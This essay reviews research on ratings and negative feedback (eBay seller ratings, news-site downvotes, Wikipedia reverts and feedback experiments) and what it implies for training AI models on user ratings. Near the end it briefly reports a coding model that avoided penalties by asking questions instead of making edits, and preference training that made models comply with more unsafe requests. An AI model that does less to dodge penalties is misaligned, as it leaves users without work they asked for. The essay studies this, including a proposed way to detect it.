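The four aspects also matched buyers' complaints imperfectly. Nearly two fifths of the negative comments that Klein and colleagues read were about items that never arrived, which none of the aspects clearly covers. Fewer than one in 20 complaints were about shipping charges, which had their own rating. In a study of images, Collins and colleagues found that detailed labels help a reward model only if they cover the attributes people care about. Similar gaps in coverage could limit what eBay's stars reveal.

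There is also no good evidence that introducing the detailed ratings improved service by itself. Sellers' scores rose by only about 0.001 stars a month in the year before the 2008 rule, and the clear improvement came when buyers could use the older, simpler "classic" rating without fear. This comparison is incomplete because there are no detailed ratings from before eBay introduced them in May 2007, so they can't show whether service improved at that point. But classic ratings had some advantages. eBay displayed them more prominently, linked the latest ones to the seller's listings and showed the buyers' comments, so other buyers could see what had gone wrong recently, whereas it combined detailed ratings into a yearly average.

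### When nearly every rating is good

Ratings are less useful when almost everyone gets a high one. Bolton and colleagues examined the feedback of 742,829 eBay users and found that 67% had a 100% positive record. Detailed ratings varied only slightly more. In June 2008, nine in ten sellers in Klein and colleagues' sample averaged between 4.35 and 4.90 stars.

That made the scale misleading for anyone who took its wording literally. eBay displayed a description beside each star rating, and four stars for shipping speed meant the seller had sent the item "quickly". But a seller who received only four-star ratings would have been in the bottom 5%, so a buyer who meant to report ordinary good service could lower the seller's average.

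Ratings can be compressed even without rating inflation, which is a rise in scores over time with no matching rise in quality. Klein and colleagues checked for inflation because it could have explained their results, and found almost no upward trend before the 2008 rule. Buyers were already generous when detailed ratings began, and fear of the seller can't fully explain why, since these ratings were anonymous. Bolton and colleagues point to research on employee evaluations, where managers also tend to give lenient ratings that differ little from one another.

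Counting the sales that buyers don't rate can help distinguish sellers who all have good scores. The economists Nosko and Tadelis proposed a measure called "effective percent positive", which Chicago Booth describes as positive ratings divided by all of a seller's transactions, including those without feedback. Suppose two sellers each make 100 sales. The first receives 60 positive ratings and one negative, and the second receives 80 positive and two negative. The first has a slightly higher percentage of positive ratings among rated sales (98.4% versus 97.6%), but the second has a higher effective percent positive (80% versus 60%).

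| | Percent positive | Effective percent positive |
|---|---|---|
| First seller | 98.4% | 60% |
| Second seller | 97.6% | 80% |

The first seller scores better on the usual measure, and the second scores better on the new one. The new measure works if unhappy buyers are more likely than happy ones to leave no feedback. They have reasons not to complain, since complaining takes effort and at least one seller has sued a buyer over negative feedback. The measure can still be unfair to a seller whose customers don't bother with ratings. It also needs a fairly high rate of feedback. About one message in 1,000 on Meta's chatbot receives a heart, so a missing heart reveals very little.

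Hui, Klein and Stahl (2024), in *Learning from Online Ratings*, also start by observing that buyers are less willing to leave a rating after a bad experience. They note it was still unclear how many sales a seller must make before its ratings reveal what kind of seller it is. This matters to newcomers, who must compete with established sellers while their records are short.

A bad sale can also hurt sellers who had no part in it. When eBay announced the 2008 rule, it said that for many buyers who had a bad experience, getting a negative rating in return was the final straw. If such a buyer leaves the site, every other seller loses a potential customer. eBay did not say how many buyers left, and the number can't be worked out from the ratings, because buyers who leave stop giving them.

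## Downvotes, reverts and explained removals in online communities

A bad rating on eBay costs a seller money, which gives the seller a reason to improve. In online communities, contributors usually have only other people's approval to lose, and they respond in different ways. On news sites, people whose comments were rated poorly then wrote more comments, and worse ones. Wikipedia editors did less work after someone reverted one of their edits, but more of what they did afterwards lasted. Both findings are observational, and the experiments in this area mostly test how to word feedback.

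### Downvotes on four news sites

Cheng, Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil and Leskovec (2014), in *How Community Feedback Shapes User Behavior*, studied reader comments on CNN, Breitbart (politics), IGN (gaming) and Allkpop (Korean entertainment). Disqus, a commenting service, supplied complete records from March 2012 to August 2013, with 42 million comments and about 140 million votes. The researchers followed only users who joined during that period, so they could track each one from the first comment.

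They first needed to measure how good or bad a set of votes feels to the person receiving it, so they asked 66 crowd workers how they would feel about getting various numbers of upvotes and downvotes. The share of votes that were upvotes explained 92% of the variance in the answers, compared with 41% for the number of upvotes. By this measure, four upvotes and one downvote count the same as 16 upvotes and four downvotes.

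A comment counted as negatively evaluated if its share of upvotes was in the lowest quarter for its site, and as positively evaluated if it was in the highest quarter. Either label required at least ten votes, which only about one comment in ten received. The cut-off for the lowest quarter was 73% on CNN, 69% on IGN, 84% on Allkpop and 96% on Breitbart, so a negatively evaluated comment could still have mostly upvotes. For example, a Breitbart comment with 19 upvotes and one downvote counted as negatively evaluated.

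Weak writers attract more downvotes, so comparing downvoted authors with upvoted ones would have been misleading. Cheng and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict a comment's share of upvotes from its wording alone, and used the prediction as a measure of text quality. They then paired authors whose comments had almost identical predicted scores but received opposite evaluations. The paired authors also had similar word counts, numbers of earlier comments and average shares of upvotes on those comments. The table shows the averages for CNN.

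| | Positive, before matching | Negative, before matching | Positive, after matching | Negative, after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number in group | 72,463 | 39,788 | 35,640 | 35,640 |
| Predicted share of upvotes | 0.885 | 0.810 | 0.828 | 0.828 |
| Words | 42.1 | 34.5 | 29.8 | 30.0 |
| Earlier comments | 507 | 735 | 596 | 607 |
| Share of upvotes on earlier comments | 0.833 | 0.650 | 0.669 | 0.668 |

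The researchers compared each author's next three comments with the one that readers had evaluated. On all four sites, text quality fell after a negative evaluation. The effect was modest, averaging about 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. Text quality did not change consistently after a positive evaluation.

Readers also rated the later comments of negatively evaluated authors lower than the wording alone would predict. On CNN, this gap averaged 48 percentage points for comments in the same thread and was much smaller in other threads. Cheng and colleagues caution that a better model of text quality might shrink the gap.

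Downvotes also didn't discourage people from commenting. In a comparison that also matched authors on how often they had posted before, authors posted about 30% more often after a negative evaluation and 20% more often after a positive one. Authors who received no votes posted about 15% less often. In the week after a negative evaluation, downvotes made up a larger share of the votes authors gave to other people's comments than in the week before, so the effects could spread through the community. Positive evaluations didn't noticeably change how authors voted.

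Cheng and colleagues tested a prediction from operant conditioning, the theory that reward makes behaviour more common and punishment makes it rarer. The prediction failed for both the quality and the quantity of comments. They suggest a community might do better to ignore bad comments than to punish them.

### What matching can't rule out

Matching makes two authors alike only in the ways the researchers measured. The predicted scores had a correlation of 0.22 with the real shares of upvotes, so they explained about 5% of the variation. But when crowd workers labelled 171 comments as good or bad without seeing the authors' names, the predictions explained 25% of the variation in those labels, while readers' votes explained only 12%.

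That still leaves most differences in quality unmeasured. The model used pairs of adjacent words, which are poor evidence of whether a claim is false or a reply misses the point, though a reader may notice both. If one of two "equal" comments was really worse, its author's later comments may have been worse for the same reason. For example, someone in an angry mood might write a provocative comment, receive downvotes and then quickly write several more that they might have written even without the downvotes.

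Cheng and colleagues considered whether arguments between users could explain their results. They rejected this as the only explanation because the changes continued in other threads and the voters differed greatly from one comment to the next. This makes a single running quarrel unlikely, but a bad week could still have affected everything the commenter wrote.

Regression to the mean, the tendency of an unusual result to be followed by a more ordinary one, may also affect the comparison. Before matching, negatively evaluated comments had an average predicted score of 0.810, and positively evaluated comments 0.885. The matched comments averaged 0.828, above the negative group's average and below the positive group's. Some negatively evaluated authors may therefore have been matched on a comment that was unusually good for them, and their next comments would tend to be worse regardless of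 the votes. Matching on earlier votes reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the researchers didn't match the text of earlier comments. Regression to the mean should also have made the positively evaluated authors improve, but they didn't do so consistently, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

The comparison with authors who received no votes is even weaker. A comment may get no votes because few people read it, and an author in a quiet thread has less to reply to. A site could test the effect of votes directly by hiding them from a random half of authors and comparing what the two halves wrote next.

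*Negative Peer Feedback and User Content Generation* (Zhu, Khern-am-nuai and Yu, 2024) found that users of a restaurant review platform were more likely to stay after negative feedback than after none, which matches part of what Cheng and colleagues had found for news comments. Attention could explain both results, since even a downvote shows that somebody read the post. It would also explain why positive and negative evaluations both made authors post more often, though attention alone wouldn't make their writing worse.

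### Reverts on Wikipedia

Wikipedia editors can respond to bad work more forcefully by reverting an article, which restores an earlier version and discards the changes made since. In *Don't Bite the Newbies*, Halfaker, Kittur and Riedl (2011) examined 400,000 edits to English Wikipedia, each by a different registered editor. Other people had reverted half of these edits, and the sample excluded reverts of vandalism. For each editor, the researchers compared the four weeks after the edit with the week before it.

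In the first week, editors whose work had stood increased their activity by about 0.3 standard deviations, while reverted editors reduced theirs by 0.1. Reverted editors also had about half the odds of still editing at least eight weeks later (regression coefficient −0.681), and those who stayed were less active than other editors who stayed.

After being reverted, editors made edits that other people accepted more often. Before the revert, others had undone about 11% of edits. That share fell by about 4 percentage points for reverted editors, while editors in the comparison group had more of their work undone each week. Halfaker and colleagues left the original revert out of the 11%, so the fall isn't just a return to normal after one bad edit.

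Some of the improvement came from caution. Compared with the other group, reverted editors changed 75 to 100 fewer words per edit, and from the second week they removed text that was less well established. Editors can easily avoid reverts by correcting commas, so a lower revert rate doesn't by itself show that their editing has improved.

To allow for this, the researchers also measured productivity as the number of words an editor added multiplied by the number of later revisions those words survived. Fifty words that survive ten revisions score 500, while 100 words that survive three score 300. Productivity rose more among reverted editors than among the others, even when the average included people who had left. Editors who had already been productive gained less. However, the same sentence scores higher in an article that people revise often, so editors could also raise their scores by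 moving to busier articles.

Newcomers lost the most activity after a revert. Editors with less than a month's experience took more than four weeks to catch up with newcomers who had not been reverted, while those with more than a year's experience caught up within two weeks. Editors reverted by a newcomer recovered within two weeks, but those reverted by a veteran had still not recovered after four. Halfaker and colleagues suggest that veterans may be worse at keeping people motivated, or may be better at recognizing unhelpful editors and driving them away.

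The study's main limit is that reverts were not assigned at random. The researchers adjusted for experience and for several features of each edit, but people whose edits attract reverts may have been more likely to leave anyway. People may also be discouraged without being criticized. Halfaker and colleagues cite an earlier finding by Zhang and Zhu that people who had created a Wikipedia page contributed less after someone else edited it, whether the other person added text or removed it.

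The results for reverts are nearly the opposite of those for downvotes. One possible explanation is that a revert cancels the work, so repeating the edit takes effort and may achieve nothing, whereas a downvoted comment can stay where it was. A revert also resembles localized feedback, because it applies to one edit and the editor can compare the two versions to see exactly what someone rejected. Contributors' aims may differ too, since someone who wants a reaction can get one from downvotes. These studies can't separate the explanations, and they don't show that giving reasons helps, because an editor can revert without giving one. Halfaker and colleagues recommend that people who revert an edit also explain how to improve it, but they didn't test this.

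### Experiments with written messages

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2013), in *Effects of peer feedback on contribution*, tested four kinds of written feedback in a field experiment on Wikipedia. Positive messages praised the work, and negative ones warned or reprimanded the editor. Directive messages gave instructions or goals, for example by pointing to a guideline and a template. Social messages were simply friendly. The recipients didn't know they were part of an experiment. The table gives the results for newcomers, as summarized in Reagle's teaching notes, *Collaborative struggles and successes*.

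| Message | Performance on the task in question | General motivation to contribute |
|---|---|---|
| Negative | Improved | No effect |
| Directive | Improved | No effect |
| Positive | No effect | Improved |
| Social | No effect | Improved |

None of the messages had much effect on experienced editors.

This experiment is better evidence of cause than the studies of votes and reverts, because the researchers controlled which messages people received. It shows that criticism can improve a newcomer's work on a task without a measurable loss of motivation. That is consistent with the finding that reverts discourage newcomers, because a message, unlike a revert, leaves the person's work in place. The negative messages in the experiment were also milder than many that Wikipedia editors send, and harsher ones might have discouraged people.

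The directive messages are the closest to an explained correction, since they told the editor what to do. Both they and the reprimands improved work on the task, but the summary doesn't show which helped more. The experiment also measured general motivation, which many studies of feedback leave out, so it could detect side effects.

The wording of a rejection can matter even if the decision stays the same. In *Defense Mechanism or Socialization Tactic?*, Geiger, Halfaker and colleagues experimented with the notices that Wikipedia editors send to people whose contributions they have rejected, and found that personal messages in the active voice worked better than the standard notices. This supports changing how editors word rejections, but it doesn't show whether they should give a reason.

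Working with others can also weaken the effect of feedback. In *Effects of Collective Socialization on Newcomers’ Response to Feedback in Online Communities*, Tausczik, Farzan and colleagues (2018) report an observational study of students who edited Wikipedia for a class. Students who worked fairly independently made more edits after criticism, presumably to fix their mistakes, but students with support from their peers did not. The researchers then ran two experiments in which paid workers edited articles alone or in a group. Working in a group weakened the effect of both praise and criticism.

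None of these experiments compared a sanction given with a reason to the same sanction given without one. A community could do so by having moderators remove posts as usual and attach a specific reason to a random half of the removals. It would then need to count later acceptable posts and departures as well as violations, because violations also fall when people stop posting.

### One downvote, several complaints

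An exchange on a discussion forum illustrates why an author may want a reason for a downvote. One participant complained that a downvote there could mean that the post was welcome but badly written, that the author's attitude didn't belong on the site, or that the reader disliked the tone. Another replied that explanations take effort to write and that people often carry on as before after receiving one. This exchange doesn't show how common either experience is.

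Depending on what a downvote means, an author might rewrite the post, change how they treat other people, or ignore the vote. Suppose half of the downvotes on a post are about its writing, 30% about the author's attitude and 20% about tone. An author who fixes only the writing has dealt with half the objections. Another ten downvotes in the same proportions would confirm that the post was unpopular but wouldn't help the author decide what to change.

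Votes can also reflect loyalties. Cheng and colleagues examined how people who voted on the same comment had voted on one another in the previous 30 days. The voters were most clearly divided into mutually supportive camps when the comment's upvotes and downvotes were about equal. An author can't prevent downvotes based on loyalty by writing more clearly.

A thumbs-down on a chatbot's answer is ambiguous in the same way as a downvote on a comment. Training has to resolve the ambiguity through credit assignment, and a reward model can do this by comparing thousands of rated answers and learning which features usually go with disapproval. A commenter has to guess, mainly from the votes on their own work, but knows the site's customs and can ask someone what was wrong.

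### Which findings apply to models

People decide how to respond to a rating. They can resent it, answer with a downvote of their own, or leave. Sellers on eBay could also retaliate against buyers. A model in training has no such choice, because the developer's software changes its parameters directly. A small enough penalty on an answer makes that answer less likely after the same prompt. So although downvoted authors post more often, that is no reason to expect a penalized model to repeat its mistake out of defiance.

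Penalties can still make a model's answers worse, but for different reasons. When Razin and colleagues trained models to prefer one refusal over another, the models complied with more unsafe requests because probability moved from refusals to other answers. Cheng and colleagues also found worse behaviour after negative feedback. Neither finding supports the other, because the models' behaviour changed through token probabilities, which play no part in the Cheng result, and not through how an author feels.

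The advice to ignore bad contributions doesn't apply to AI training either. On the news sites, authors who received no votes posted less. But in training based on ratings, an unrated answer usually contributes nothing to the update, so ignoring a bad answer doesn't make the model less likely to repeat the behaviour.

Written feedback makes the contrast between people and models less sharp. In self-distillation, the model reads a complaint, and what it learns depends on how it interprets that complaint. A vague complaint can therefore mislead a model as well as a person. Still, polite wording may not help a model for the same reasons it may help a new Wikipedia editor. Researchers could test whether tone matters by training two copies of a model on the same corrections, one set curt and the other friendly, and comparing the results.

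Findings about the people who give ratings apply more readily, because chatbot ratings also come from people. Chatbot users don't have to fear retaliation as eBay's buyers did, but the answers they choose to rate can still be unrepresentative. Standards also differ between groups. A 95% share of upvotes was poor on Breitbart but good on CNN. If a developer pools ratings from two equally large groups of users, one of which approves 95% of answers and the other 70%, the pooled baseline is 0.825. A typical answer to the first group then has an average advantage of +0.125, and a typical answer to the second has −0.125, although both are ordinary by their own users' standards. If the groups prefer different styles or ask for different things, training will favour what the more generous group receives.

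The 48-point gap on CNN suggests another source of error. If a bad first impression lowers the ratings of later comments in a thread, a chatbot user who is annoyed by one answer may also reject the next, even if it is good. Training would then penalize the second answer because of the user's annoyance at the first. A developer could test this hypothesis by replacing the first answer in some conversations with a worse one and comparing the ratings of identical second answers.

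Findings about people who receive ratings apply to AI training only where they depend on incentives and not on feelings or reputation. The collapse in an eBay seller's sales after a first negative rating has no direct equivalent in training, because it depends on other buyers seeing the rating. The findings about sellers leaving the site and Wikipedia newcomers losing motivation don't apply either. The smaller, safer edits of reverted editors are a better match, because changing less text leaves less for others to reject, whatever the editors' motives. A model can also lower its risk of a penalty by doing less, as Cursor's coding model did when it asked questions instead of making risky edits.

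A developer could adapt Halfaker and colleagues' productivity measure to check a coding model for such caution. The developer would count how many edits per request remain in the code, using requests of similar difficulty.
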